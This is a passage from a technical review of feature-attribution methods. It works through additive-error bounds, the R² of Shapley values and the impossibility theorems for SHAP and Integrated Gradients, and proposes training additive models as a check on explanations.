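$$\sum_S |c_S - (M\phi)_S| \;\ge\; \sum_S y_S \big(c_S - (M\phi)_S\big) = \sum_S y_S\, c_S$$

So any permitted set of weights gives a lower bound. For example, under deletion error, removing either or both features from the AND of two features changes the output by 1. If each single-feature subset has weight +1 and the pair has weight −1, the weights on the subsets containing each feature sum to zero, and the bound is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. Scores of 1/2 for each feature reach this bound, with an error of 1/2 for each single deletion and 0 for the joint deletion, so the minimum total error is exactly 1.

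**What is proved.** The lower-bound theorems in the paper establish that permitted dual weights give a valid bound. They do not give a growth rate. You and colleagues obtained the rate by solving the programs numerically for $d$ from 2 to 20 and fitting exponential curves to the results:

- The minimum total deletion error of one product is about $-1.030 + e^{-1.171 + 0.665d}$.
- The minimum total insertion error of two overlapping products is about $4.778 + e^{1.332 + 0.198d}$.

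The appendix labels both growth rates as conjectures, although the paper's list of contributions describes the growing bound as proved. Versions with squared instead of absolute errors gave similar rates, 0.626 and 0.192.

Another theorem in the appendix shows that the error depends heavily on whether the test inserts or deletes features. For a single product of any number of features, the minimum total insertion error is at most 1, because scores of zero give the wrong sum only for the full set. By contrast, the minimum total deletion error for a product of 20 features is about 185,000.

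The difference comes from the constant each test starts from. The output is 1 for the full input and 0 for every other subset. An insertion test starts from the output for the empty input, which is wrong only for the full input, while a deletion test starts from the output for the full input, which is wrong for all the other subsets. If the deletion test allowed a free constant, its total error would also drop to at most 1. Starting from the full input is still reasonable, since users want that prediction explained.

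You et al. conclude that per-feature networks are "fundamentally incapable of modeling high-dimensional data". This is too strong for the networks they define, in which each feature's coefficient can depend on the whole input. The contributions in such a network can add up to the right output for every input. The bounds limit how well those contributions predict the effect of adding or removing features. The paper proposes scoring groups of features instead, which brings the errors for both adding and removing features to zero for polynomials if the groups match the products.

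### Total error and average error

Both minima have closed forms. The derivations below are not from *Sum-of-Parts*, which relies on the numerical fits.

Start with deletion error for a single product. All features play the same role, and the total error is a convex function of the scores, so some best solution gives every feature the same score $a$. Deleting $k$ features then has an error of $|1 - ka|$, and there are $\binom{d}{k}$ ways to choose them. For even $d$ the total is lowest at $a = 2/d$:

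$$\sum_{k=1}^{d} \binom{d}{k} \left| 1 - \frac{2k}{d} \right| = \binom{d}{d/2} - 1$$

For odd $d$, the minimum is the same expression with $(d-1)/2$ in place of $d/2$. The total is 251 for 10 features and 184,755 for 20. The fitted curve gives about 239 and 185,163, so it fits well over the range You and colleagues computed. It would eventually underestimate the total as more features are added, because the exact total nearly doubles with each added feature while the fitted curve grows by a factor of only 1.94.

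The exponential growth in the conjecture is therefore correct. But the average error over the $2^d$ subsets falls from 0.245 at $d = 10$ to 0.176 at $d = 20$, and for large $d$ it is close to $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$. With 100 features it is 0.08. Nearly all subsets of the 100 features contain between 40 and 60 of them, so a score of 0.02 per feature predicts that removing such a subset changes the output by between 0.8 and 1.2, and the true change is 1. The same scores are useless for small deletions, because removing one feature also changes the output by 1, while its score predicts a change of 0.02.

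Squared errors behave the same way. The best common score is then $2/(d+1)$, the minimum total squared error is $2^d/(d+1) - 1$, and the average squared error is close to $1/(d+1)$.

Setting every score to zero gives an upper bound on the minimum insertion error for the two overlapping products. The first product equals 1 whenever $S$ contains blocks 1 and 2, which leaves $2^{d/3}$ possibilities for block 3. The second product also equals 1 for $2^{d/3}$ choices of $S$, so the total error is $2 \cdot 2^{d/3} = 2^{d/3+1}$. At $d = 18$ this is 128, but the fitted curve puts the minimum at 138. The curve is also too high at every smaller multiple of three, so it should not be used as a lower bound.

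From $d = 9$ onwards, no scores have a lower error than all zeros. This follows from the sharp form of Khintchine's inequality, which Fang and Wang (2026) state in *A Two-regime Khintchine Inequality and an Improved Bound*. By this inequality, if each number in a list $\phi$ gets a random sign, the average absolute value of the sum is at least $\|\phi\|/\sqrt{2}$, where $\|\phi\|$ is the square root of the sum of squares. For sums over random subsets, the average is at least half that bound. With nine features, the absolute predictions of any scores $\phi$ therefore add up to at least $181\,\|\phi\|$ over the 512 subsets. Only 15 subsets have a non-zero output, and they can offset at most $90\,\|\phi\|$ of this. The gap widens as $d$ grows.

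The minimum total error is thus $2^{d/3+1}$ when $d$ is a multiple of three and at least nine. It grows by 26 percent per feature, while the average error per subset is 0.0005 at $d = 18$ and tends to zero as $d$ grows. By this measure, the best explanation of the function is that no feature matters, yet removing any single feature of block 2 from the full input changes the output from 2 to 0.

### The largest error

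A theorem bounds the worst error of the best additive fit for any number of features $d$. An additive function satisfies $f(S) + f(T) = f(S \cup T) + f(S \cap T)$ for all sets $S$ and $T$. If $f$ violates this equation by at most $\varepsilon$ for every pair of sets, then some sum of single-feature scores plus a constant is within $K\varepsilon$ of $f$ on every subset, where $K$ does not depend on $d$. *Approximate Modularity Revisited* (2016) defines $K$, and *Approximate modularity* (2020) reports an upper bound of 12.62 for it.

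The result is limited because $\varepsilon$ covers pairs of *sets* of features and can grow with $d$. If every two features have an interaction of 0.01, two separate sets of 50 features have 2,500 interactions between them, so $\varepsilon$ is at least 25.

For the AND function, $\varepsilon$ is 1 for any number of features $d$. If the constant term can be chosen freely, the lowest achievable worst-case error is $(d-1)/(2d)$. This rises slowly towards 1/2, the error of a constant of 1/2 with all scores at zero.

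### The share of variation explained

$R^2$ compares the error with how much the output varies, and for AND it gives a different picture again. The best additive $R^2$ is the single-feature share of the squared parity coefficients, leaving out the constant, because parity terms are uncorrelated, as the lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) prove. For AND, every parity coefficient has the same size, $2^{-d}$. There are $d$ single-feature terms among $2^d - 1$ non-constant ones, so

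$$R^2_{\text{AND}} = \frac{d}{2^d - 1}$$

The table compares the four measures. The explanation must be exact on the full input in the deletion columns, and it can include a free constant in the last two columns.

| Features in the AND | Total deletion error | Average deletion error | Worst error | Best $R^2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 67% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 43% |
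| 10 | 251 | 0.245 | 0.45 | 1% |
| 20 | 184,755 | 0.176 | 0.475 | 0.002% |

The average error shrinks while $R^2$ collapses because the output hardly varies. The AND of 20 features returns 0 for all but one of about a million masked inputs, so a constant prediction of 0, with no scores at all, is correct for nearly every mask and has a small average error. $R^2$ measures how much the scores improve on a constant, and here they add almost nothing. The average error is the better measure of how far off a prediction will typically be in the units of the output, while $R^2$ better measures how well the scores distinguish between masked inputs.

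### Why Shapley values can have a negative R²

The $R^2$ values in the table belong to the best additive fit. Shapley values are a different choice of scores, and on the same function they do much worse as predictors. Each feature of an AND has a Shapley value of $1/d$, so the explanation predicts $|S|/d$ for a set $S$. A mask that keeps half of the features gets a prediction of 0.5, and the true output is 0. Working out the sums gives

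$$R^2_{\text{Shapley}} = 1 - \frac{(d+1)\,2^{d-2}/d \; - \; 1}{1 - 2^{-d}}$$

This is 0.33 for two features, −0.90 for three and about −280 for ten.

A least-squares fit with a free constant can never have a negative $R^2$ on the masks it was fitted to, because setting every score to zero and predicting the average already gives an $R^2$ of zero. Shapley values can have a negative $R^2$ because they must reproduce the output on the empty and the full input exactly. The AND function rises only when the last feature is added, but the Shapley explanation spreads that rise evenly over all $d$ steps. At $d = 10$, about nine tenths of the squared error comes from the predictions being too high on average. Correcting the constant would raise $R^2$ only to about −25, because each Shapley score is 0.1 and the best-fitting score is 0.002.

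Shapley values are commonly called an optimal additive fit. This is consistent with the above, because they are optimal only under that constraint and with their own weighting of the subsets. *HyperSHAP* (2025), which applies Shapley values to tuning machine-learning systems, therefore measures accuracy with a version of $R^2$ that uses those weights.

*Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016) proves that every rule whose scores depend linearly on the outputs is the solution to some least-squares problem with linear constraints. This includes leave-one-out and even arbitrary linear formulas. Calling scores the best fit is therefore informative only if the weights and constraints are also given.

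### Votes, parities and random functions

AND is an extreme case, and other functions of many features behave quite differently under the same equal-weight $R^2$. In a majority vote, the output is "yes" if more than half of the features are present. Yu (2026), in *A Sharp Small-Coefficient Variant of Khintchine's Inequality and the Sharp π/2 Theorem*, gives the exact additive share for an odd number of voters:

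$$R^2_{\text{majority}} = \frac{d}{4^{d-1}} \binom{d-1}{(d-1)/2}^2 \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{2}{\pi} \approx 64\%$$

| Function | $d = 3$ | $d = 11$ | $d = 101$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One feature decides, the rest do nothing | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Majority vote | 75% | 67% | 64% |
| AND | 43% | 0.5% | practically 0 |
| Random function (average) | 43% | 0.5% | practically 0 |
| Parity of all features | 0% | 0% | 0% |

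A majority vote contains interactions of every odd order up to $d$, and their number grows rapidly as voters are added. Even so, the share of variance explained by the best additive fit levels off at 64 percent. The additive fit rises in a straight line with the number of yes votes, while the actual outcome jumps from no to yes at the halfway point, and the mismatch between the two grows little as voters are added.

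Yu also proves that 2/π is an approximate upper limit for yes/no functions that output "yes" for half of all masks and in which no single feature has much influence. The additive share of such a function can exceed 2/π only by an amount proportional to the square of the largest single-feature coefficient. So a balanced yes/no decision that depends only slightly on each of many features can't be much more additive than a majority vote.

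Fang and Wang prove a lower bound for linear threshold functions, which add up weighted features and output "yes" if the sum passes a threshold. The constant and the single-feature terms together account for at least 55.1 percent of the sum of the squared coefficients, regardless of the weights or the number of features. A conjecture from the late 1990s, still open according to their paper, puts the bound at 2/π. If the function outputs "yes" and "no" equally often, the constant is zero and the bound applies directly to $R^2$.

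It does not apply to unbalanced votes, and AND shows why. AND is also a threshold function, one that requires every voter. With outputs coded as +1 and −1, the constant alone carries 99.6 percent of the squared coefficients at $d = 10$, so the theorem is satisfied before any feature gets a score. Raising the threshold in a vote of 100 features moves the additive share from one regime to the other:

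| Features required out of 100 | Best additive $R^2$ |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | 64% |
| 55 | 47% |
| 60 | 15% |
| 100 | practically 0 |

Random masks keep 50 of 100 features, give or take 5. They therefore rarely reach a threshold of 60, so the scores have little variation to explain across most of the sample.

Balance alone does not guarantee a good fit either. The Tribes function divides the features into separate small groups and outputs "yes" if at least one group is complete. With five groups of three features the additive share is 32 percent, and with 89 groups of seven it is under 4 percent, although both versions output "yes" for about half of all masks. *Kruskal-Katona for convex sets, with applications* (2019) proves a lower bound for monotone functions, in which adding a feature never turns a "yes" into a "no". The constant and single-feature terms carry at least a multiple of $(\log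 d)^2/d$ of the squared coefficients, and Tribes shows that no better bound of this kind is possible. The additive share of a balanced monotone function can therefore go to zero as features are added, but it cannot fall exponentially.

A completely random function, with an independent random output for each mask, has an average additive share of $d/(2^d - 1)$, the same as AND, so an additive fit captures little of it once there are more than a handful of features. A neural network with random weights behaves very differently. Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, analysed very wide networks before training, on inputs coded as +1 and −1, and showed that the expected squared parity coefficient of each set of order $k$ shrinks like $1/d^k$. The number of such sets grows like $d^k/k!$, so each order's share of the variation approaches a constant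 as $d$ grows.

That constant depends on the architecture. For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which pass positive values and turn negative ones into zero) and no bias terms, Yang and Salman's formula puts the single-feature share at about 73 percent for large $d$. They also found that deep networks with S-shaped activations and large weights come close to random noise, where the share is near zero. These results are for untrained networks, so they are better evidence of what is possible than of how any model in use behaves.

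### Trained models of tabular data

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measured the additive share of trained models over real data instead of masked inputs. This is the share of a model's variation across a dataset that a generalised additive model (GAM), a sum of one curve per feature, can reproduce. They prove that if the features are statistically independent, the best such sum consists of the model's partial dependence curves. A partial dependence curve shows the average prediction as one feature varies and the others keep the values they have in the data. Like the parity calculation, the proof splits the model into uncorrelated parts of each order, and the best additive fit keeps the constant and first-order parts.

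One study trained four kinds of model on 13 tabular datasets with 5 to 57 input columns. It then turned each explanation into curves, added up the curves and compared the sums with the model's predictions on held-out data.

| Explanation method | $R^2$, curves simply added | $R^2$, one fitted coefficient per curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partial dependence | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| SHAP | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| LIME | 0.54 | 0.76 |

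So about four fifths of the variation in these models' predictions was additive. On the classification tasks, a GAM trained directly on the data was also almost as accurate as the black-box models, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.900 against 0.917 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). On average, interactions contributed little to these models.

Shapley values did well here but very poorly on the AND function. The two results are compatible because Selbæk and Hammer let a feature's contribution vary with its value and test it on real rows, while the AND calculation uses one fixed score per feature and tests it on heavily masked inputs. Selbæk and Hammer did get negative $R^2$ values when they deliberately damaged the explanations. Shuffling the values within each partial dependence curve, which keeps the effect sizes but assigns them to the wrong feature values, lowered $R^2$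 from 0.70 to −0.65.

The study has two limitations as evidence of how error changes with the number of features. Its figures are averages over datasets, so they do not show whether the 57-column models were less additive than the 5-column one. Real features are also correlated, and the partial dependence sum is then no longer the best additive fit. In 48 percent of the results for the other methods, the explanation reproduced the model better than this sum, which was supposed to be the ceiling.

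The scores themselves can also be used to test for additivity. If a model is additive, a feature's SHAP score depends only on that feature's own value. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves an approximate converse for any region of the data. If the other features affect each SHAP score by no more than an error of $\varepsilon$, there is a GAM whose mean squared error in that region is at most $d^2 \varepsilon$. The factor of $d^2$ allows for all $d$ deviations pointing the same way, and a factor of $d$ would be enough if they were uncorrelated. Either way, to give the same guarantee, the other features must affect each score much less in a model with 100 features than in a model with 10. The paper suggests measuring the error of the fitted GAM directly, which avoids the loose bound.

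### Many weak pair interactions

AND and parity have interactions of very high order, and few people would expect a practical model to need all of its features at once. A more plausible worry is that a long input contains a great many weak interactions between pairs. Code each feature as $z_i = +1$ if it is kept and $z_i = -1$ if it is removed, and consider

$$f = \sum_i b_i z_i + \sum_{i<j} c_{ij} z_i z_j$$

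with independent random coefficients that average zero. Let $r$ be the variance of a pair coefficient relative to that of a single-feature coefficient. There are $d$ single terms and $d(d-1)/2$ pairs, so the additive share of the expected variation is

$$\frac{d}{d + r\,d(d-1)/2} = \frac{1}{1 + (d-1)\,r/2}$$

With $r = 0.02$, a typical pair coefficient is about a seventh of the size of a single-feature one. The additive share is 92 percent with 10 features, 50 percent with 101 and 9 percent with 1,001. It falls because the number of interactions per feature grows, while the strength of individual interactions does not increase.

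If each feature interacts with a fixed number $k$ of others, as words might interact mostly with their neighbours, only $dk/2$ pairs interact. The share becomes $1/(1 + kr/2)$, which does not depend on $d$. The growth of the error therefore depends on how the number of interaction partners per feature changes as the input gets longer.

The additive share also depends on how interactions are coded. The terms $z_i z_j$ are parity terms, but a model builder might find it more natural to use AND terms, which add something only when both features are present. Two thirds of the variation of a two-feature AND is additive. If the model consists only of AND terms, one for every pair, with independent coefficients that average zero, the additive share is two thirds at every $d$. If the AND terms all have the same positive weight, their single-feature parts reinforce each other, and the share is $(2d-2)/(2d-1)$,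 which rises with $d$.

| Model | $d = 10$ | $d = 101$ | $d = 1{,}001$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parity terms for all pairs, $r = 0.02$ | 92% | 50% | 9% |
| Parity terms, 8 partners per feature, $r = 0.02$ | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| AND terms for all pairs, random signs | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| AND terms for all pairs, equal weights | 95% | 99.5% | 99.95% |

The $R^2$ of 99.5 percent in the last row can be misleading. With equal weights of 1, the output is the number of pairs with both features present. At $d = 101$, removing one feature from the full input lowers the output by 100, but the best-fitting score for that feature is 50. The explanation is therefore wrong by a factor of two on the simplest test a user could run. The score is lower because random masks keep about half of the features, so each feature that is present belongs to only about 50 complete pairs.

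Changing the masks can also rescue a fit that looked hopeless. Suppose each feature stays in the input with probability $q$, independently of the others. The best additive share for AND is then

$$\frac{d\,q^{d-1}(1-q)}{1 - q^d}$$

which is $d/(2^d - 1)$ when $q$ is 1/2. If the masks remove one feature on average, so that $q = 1 - 1/d$, the share is 59 percent at $d = 10$ and levels off at $1/(e-1)$, or 58 percent, instead of collapsing. The model is the same AND function throughout. Whether additive error grows with the number of features depends on the function, on the measure of error and on the masks, and a growth rate quoted without all three has no definite meaning.

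## When do single-feature scores support conclusions about a model?

Users of attribution methods tend to ask narrow questions, such as whether a higher income would get a loan approved or whether a classifier relies on the watermark on an X-ray. They rarely need to predict a model's output under thousands of random masks. Single-feature scores can lead to the correct answer to a narrow question even when the additive fit is poor, but a perfect fit doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

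Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores can be no better than random guessing for inferring how the output responds to changes in a feature near the current input. People do use the scores for this. For example, a study of clinical trials that the paper cites took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's survival results.

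### The impossibility theorem

The theorem covers every method with two properties. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the output for the input minus the average output over a baseline, which can be a single reference input or a whole dataset. It is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. SHAP with marginal removal has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients for sufficiently smooth models. If feature $j$ enters an additive model through the function $f_j$, only one score is possible:

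$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$$

The score measures the curve's height at the input relative to its average height over the baseline, so it does not depend on the slope at the input.

Here is a small example. A feature takes values from 0 to 10, spread evenly across the dataset, and the input has the value 7. The user wants to know whether the output would rise or fall if the value went up by 1. Consider three models:

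- Model A returns the value itself.
- Model B rises steadily from 0 to 8 as the value goes from 0 to 6, falls to 6 by the time the value reaches 8, and then stays flat.
- Model C returns 6 for all values up to 6, and the value itself above that.

| Model | Response between 6 and 8 | Output at 7 | Average output | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | rises by 1 per unit | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| B | falls by 1 per unit | 7 | 5 | 2 |
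| C | rises by 1 per unit | 7 | 6.8 | 0.2 |

Models A and B have the same output and the same score but respond in opposite directions. Models A and C respond identically near the input, but one's score is ten times the other's. Adding more features to these models as separate terms would not change any of the three scores.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is always possible. For any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both. The construction has three steps:

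1. Draw the desired behaviour as a curve in a neighbourhood of the input. This also fixes the output at the input itself.
2. Work out the average that the curve must have over the baseline, which is the output at the input minus the desired score.
3. Continue the curve outside the neighbourhood as a straight line, and choose the slope that produces this average.

The third step needs a baseline with some weight outside the neighbourhood, since otherwise there is nothing to adjust. It also needs a class of models rich enough to contain the functions that show the chosen behaviour near the input and continue piecewise linearly elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition because they compute piecewise linear functions. Linear models do not meet it, and for them the scores identify the response.

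Suppose a user decides whether to answer "falls" using only the scores and possibly a coin flip, and gives that answer with probability $\tau$. Models A and B have the same scores, so this probability is the same for both. The user is right about B with probability $\tau$ and right about A with probability $1 - \tau$. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the user ignored the scores and guessed. In statistical terms, sensitivity and specificity cannot add up to more than 1.

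Both rates refer to the least favourable model of each kind, so a rule could work for most models without contradicting the theorem. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also analysed an average case, using the one-feature models $F(x) = ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. At $x = 1$, the score and the slope have opposite signs between 25 and 50 percent of the time if the baseline average of $x^n$ lies between 1/2 and 1. The proof also requires $x$ to average zero over the baseline, a condition the paper's statement omits. With $n = 2$ and a baseline variance of 0.6, for example, the signs differ about 30 percent of the time.

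### Tests on trained networks

Networks trained on real data might be better behaved than the worst case. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues used five tabular datasets, which covered wine, credit, chess, protein and abalone data, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each, with different random seeds, and computed scores for 20 test inputs per network. For each feature they made 20 copies of the input and moved the feature to evenly spaced values within 10 percent of its range in either direction. The outputs for these copies provided the correct answers to two questions:

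- **Recourse:** is the output higher on average when the feature goes up or when it goes down? The test predicts "up" if the score exceeds a threshold.
- **Spurious features:** does moving the feature change the output more than 80 percent of comparable movements do? The test predicts "yes" if the size of the score exceeds a threshold.

Each test used forty thresholds to plot a curve of true positives against false positives. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to the line for random guessing in almost all of the experiments. Three methods that are more local did much better on some of the tabular tasks: plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and a version of LIME that samples close to the input. These also failed on other tasks, and a user could not tell from the scores whether a method had worked or failed. On images, every method was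 close to random guessing.

The tabular results are stronger evidence against SHAP than the image results, because simpler methods sometimes succeeded on the same networks and questions. The image results are harder to interpret because plain gradients failed there too, so completeness cannot fully explain the failures. The questions were also about single pixels, while the SHAP software masked groups of pixels to save time. The paper presents all of these results as curves, without a summary number to show how close the methods came to guessing.

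### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question first and then running the model on inputs that answer it. If an applicant wants to know what an extra 5,000 in income would do, one model evaluation settles the matter. Broader questions take more. Suppose a user wants to know whether the output changes by at least $\varepsilon$ anywhere as a feature increases by up to $\delta$, and knows that the output never changes faster than $L$ per unit. The user tries $n$ random values in that range and reports an effect if the output changes at any of them. This procedure never raises a false alarm, and the paper gives its chance of detecting a real effect as

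$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

If $p$ features can move together, the formula uses the fraction $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$ raised to the power $p$. The paper's example is a watermark of ten pixels, with $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, which requires about 22,000 evaluations for a 90 percent chance of detection. The true requirement can be higher, because the formula holds only if the largest change happens away from the edges of the tested range. If it happens in a corner, the fraction is half as large for each feature, and the requirement rises to about 22 million.

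The same calculation for one feature gives 5 evaluations, or 11 if the largest change is at the edge. These numbers do not depend on how many other features the model has, so checking each of $d$ features separately takes at most $11d$ evaluations at these settings. The number of evaluations grows exponentially only with the number of features that can change together in the question being asked. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no other way of choosing the inputs avoids this growth if the user knows nothing about the model except how steep it can be.

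### Do real models resemble the constructed ones?

The models in the theorem's proof are ordinary enough that training could plausibly produce them. Model B, for example, is hump-shaped, as one would expect for the effect of a drug dose that helps up to a point and then harms. Bilodeau and colleagues note that limiting a model's steepness does not make the scores reliable, because the proof still works with gently sloping pieces.

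Every model in the construction is additive, so interactions don't cause the failure. A sum of scores plus a constant would reproduce the model's output exactly for every set of kept features. The scores fail because each one reduces a whole curve to a single number. This problem is separate from additive error and occurs even with one feature.

More recent work has sharpened the question of which models are simple enough. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it can rule out some pattern of predictions on a random sample that was possible before the user saw the explanation. They assume exact SHAP scores with marginal removal and prove three results:

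- For decision trees of unlimited depth, SHAP scores at one input are uninformative.
- The same holds for GAMs whose curves are trees of unlimited depth, although SHAP recovers the height of each curve at the input exactly.
- For trees of limited depth, the scores are informative.

The negative results hold because SHAP scores depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the explained input. A sufficiently deep tree can isolate each point of a finite sample in a tiny region that contains no such inputs. It can therefore produce any predictions on the sample without changing the scores. According to Günther and colleagues, the results extend to any finite number of explanations.

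The positive result is limited because an explanation only has to rule out something to count as informative. A tree that divides a feature's range into three intervals, with one value below the input, one at the input and one above it, can reproduce the conflict between models A and B. Such trees are shallow, so their scores count as informative, but the scores do not show whether the output would rise or fall.

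Günther and colleagues also correct an argument by Bilodeau and colleagues that a gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature if the neighbourhood is small enough. Bilodeau and colleagues' proof chooses the size of the neighbourhood after fixing the model, so it doesn't show that a single size works for a whole class of models. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions, because the slope can change arbitrarily fast just outside the input. Gradients become informative if there are limits on the slope and on how fast it can change.

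In practice, scores may not be complete. Nguyen tested Integrated Gradients on a mixture-of-experts language model, which sends each token through only a few of its components. The sum of the scores was far from the change in output because the selected components changed along the path from the baseline. Holding the selection fixed made the gap substantially smaller. The impossibility theorem does not formally cover incomplete scores, but scores are not more trustworthy because they accidentally fail to add up.

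*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* proposes that providers publish several SHAP explanations together, show how stable they are, and state in plain language which conclusions a reader may draw. The provider, who can run the model, would then be responsible for spotting unusable scores, instead of a patient or loan applicant, who can't run it.

### Scores as whole curves

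Enouen and Liu respond differently to the impossibility theorem. In their view, the tests use a single SHAP score for a task that requires a function. If the user also computes SHAP scores at other values of the feature, the conflict between models A and B disappears. At a value of 8, model A's score rises from 2 to 3, while model B's falls from 2 to 1.

Their main theorem states when such scores are enough. It relies on the *functional ANOVA* decomposition (ANOVA stands for analysis of variance), which writes any model as a constant plus a function for each feature, each pair, each triple and so on:

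$$F(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq D} \tilde f_S(x_S), \qquad \tilde f_S(x_S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |T|} \, \mathbb{E}[F(X) \mid X_T = x_T]$$

The second formula is the formula for AND coefficients with conditional removal. For a single input, $\tilde f_S$ is the AND coefficient of the set $S$, and functional ANOVA treats that coefficient as a function of the input. If the features are statistically independent, the parts $\tilde f_S$ are uncorrelated across the dataset and their variances add up to the variance of the model's output. A model has no interactions in this sense if every part for two or more features is zero.

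Suppose we know the SHAP scores at an input and at every input that differs from it in one feature. According to the theorem, these scores are enough to answer every yes/no question about the models in a class if and only if the models have no interactions. Without interactions, the scores give every point on each curve $\tilde f_i$, and adding the curves to the average output gives the entire model.

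When features interact, two different models can have all of these scores in common. Suppose $F = x_1 x_2$, where the features are independent and average zero. If we start from the input (0, 0) and change only one feature, the product stays at zero, and so does every SHAP score. A model that always returns zero has the same scores, but $F$ returns 1 at (1, 1).

The "exactly when" holds only if the class also contains all models without interactions, as the proof assumes. This assumption is reasonable for a user with no inside knowledge of the model. But a user who already knows that the model has the form $a x_1 x_2$ can work out the whole model from a single SHAP score at (1, 1), which equals $a/2$, despite the interaction. A parallel theorem covers Faith-SHAP, which also scores pairs and larger sets of features.

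The reply resolves the apparent conflict between the two papers: scores along whole curves are sufficient for models without interactions, but scores at one input are insufficient even for these models. The reply is less useful to someone with a single question, because computing SHAP at a neighbouring input takes many model evaluations, while running the model on that input takes one and answers the question directly.

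Looking at whole curves also shows when a score near zero means that a feature is unimportant. A zero at one input is weak evidence, because a curve can pass through its average height there. A SHAP curve that is zero everywhere is much stronger. With independent features, the SHAP function for feature $i$ is the sum of $\tilde f_S / |S|$ over all sets that contain it. Since the parts are uncorrelated,

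$$\mathbb{E}[\phi_i(X)^2] = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\tilde f_S)}{|S|^2} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{d^2} \sum_{S \ni i} \operatorname{Var}(\tilde f_S)$$

With $d$ features, the variation that involves feature $i$, alone or through interactions, is at most $d^2$ times the feature's mean squared SHAP value. This bound loosens as features are added, since the factor is 100 with 10 features and 10,000 with 100. If no interaction involves more than $k$ features, the factor is only $k^2$. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) proves that a small aggregate SHAP value justifies dropping a feature if the user both computes and averages the scores over an extended version of the data in which the features are independent. Averages over the original data do not come with this guarantee.

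### Synergy and redundancy

Functional ANOVA interactions can come from the model or from the data. Enouen and Liu call an interaction synergistic if its part $\tilde f_S$ has positive covariance with the output, and redundant if the covariance is negative.

Their example is the function $F = x + xy$, where $x$ and $y$ are standard normal variables with correlation $\rho$. The covariances of the parts with the output add up to the total variance:

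| Correlation $\rho$ | Part for $x$ | Part for $y$ | Part for the pair | Total variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 2.25 |
| 0.8 | 2.28 | 1.92 | −1.56 | 2.64 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | −3 | 3 |

The model's formula is the same in every row. When the features are independent, half of the variance comes from the pair. As their correlation grows, each feature carries more information about the other, and the pair's part must subtract what the two single-feature parts count twice. At $\rho = 0.5$, synergy and redundancy cancel in the covariance, even though the model still contains the interaction.

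### Training an additive model as a check

Enouen and Liu use their theory to propose a practical test, which is to train a GAM on the same data as the black-box model. If the GAM is about as accurate, or can reproduce the black box's predictions, they say SHAP explanations "can generally be trusted" on that dataset. If the GAM is clearly worse, they advise caution. The table shows their results for two tabular datasets and one set of bird photographs, including results for GAMs with selected interactions added.

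| Task | Black box | GAM, single features | GAM with interactions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hourly bike demand (share of variation not explained) | 6.59% | 17.4% | 6.23% |
| Tree species (accuracy) | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Bird species (accuracy) | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |
| Bird family (accuracy) | 81.8% | 53.7% | 66.8% |

The paper labels the bike figures $R^2$, but they are normalised errors, so lower is better. The bike dataset has 13 features, and much of the missing accuracy comes from an interaction between the hour and whether it is a working day, since commuters cycle at different times from weekend riders. Twenty interaction terms, each with at most three features, closed the gap. For tree species, the important pair is altitude and soil type, which are partly redundant because some soils occur only at high or low altitudes. Fifty terms, each with up to five features, beat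 the neural network.

The single-feature GAM fell short on both tabular datasets because it lacked interactions. The GAMs with interactions performed well, so poor training is an unlikely explanation.

The bird experiment used ResNet-50, a convolutional network, to classify 200 species from 37 families. For the GAM, Enouen and Liu changed the network so that each 16-by-16-pixel patch contributed to the output separately. This roughly halved the accuracy on species, to 33.2 percent. Allowing interactions within two-by-two blocks of patches raised it to 45.8 percent, but three-by-three blocks added only one more point. Enouen and Liu acknowledge that the remaining 18-point gap to the original network could come from interactions between distant patches, interactions among many patches, or an architecture that is difficult to train.

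Their further claim that SHAP in effect throws away at least 20 percentage points of accuracy on this task goes beyond the experiment, which does not measure the error of any single explanation. SHAP scores for a photograph still add up to the network's output for that photograph, so the explanation does not misclassify the bird. The experiment is good evidence that a patch's contribution depends on the rest of the picture, and hence that a wing patch with a high score in one photograph may count for little in another.

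### When the features are correlated

A GAM that passes the test is less reassuring if features are correlated. Enouen and Liu prove that every model without functional ANOVA interactions is a GAM, but that with correlated features some GAMs have such interactions. A GAM can therefore pass the test even when the theorem's guarantee for SHAP does not apply.

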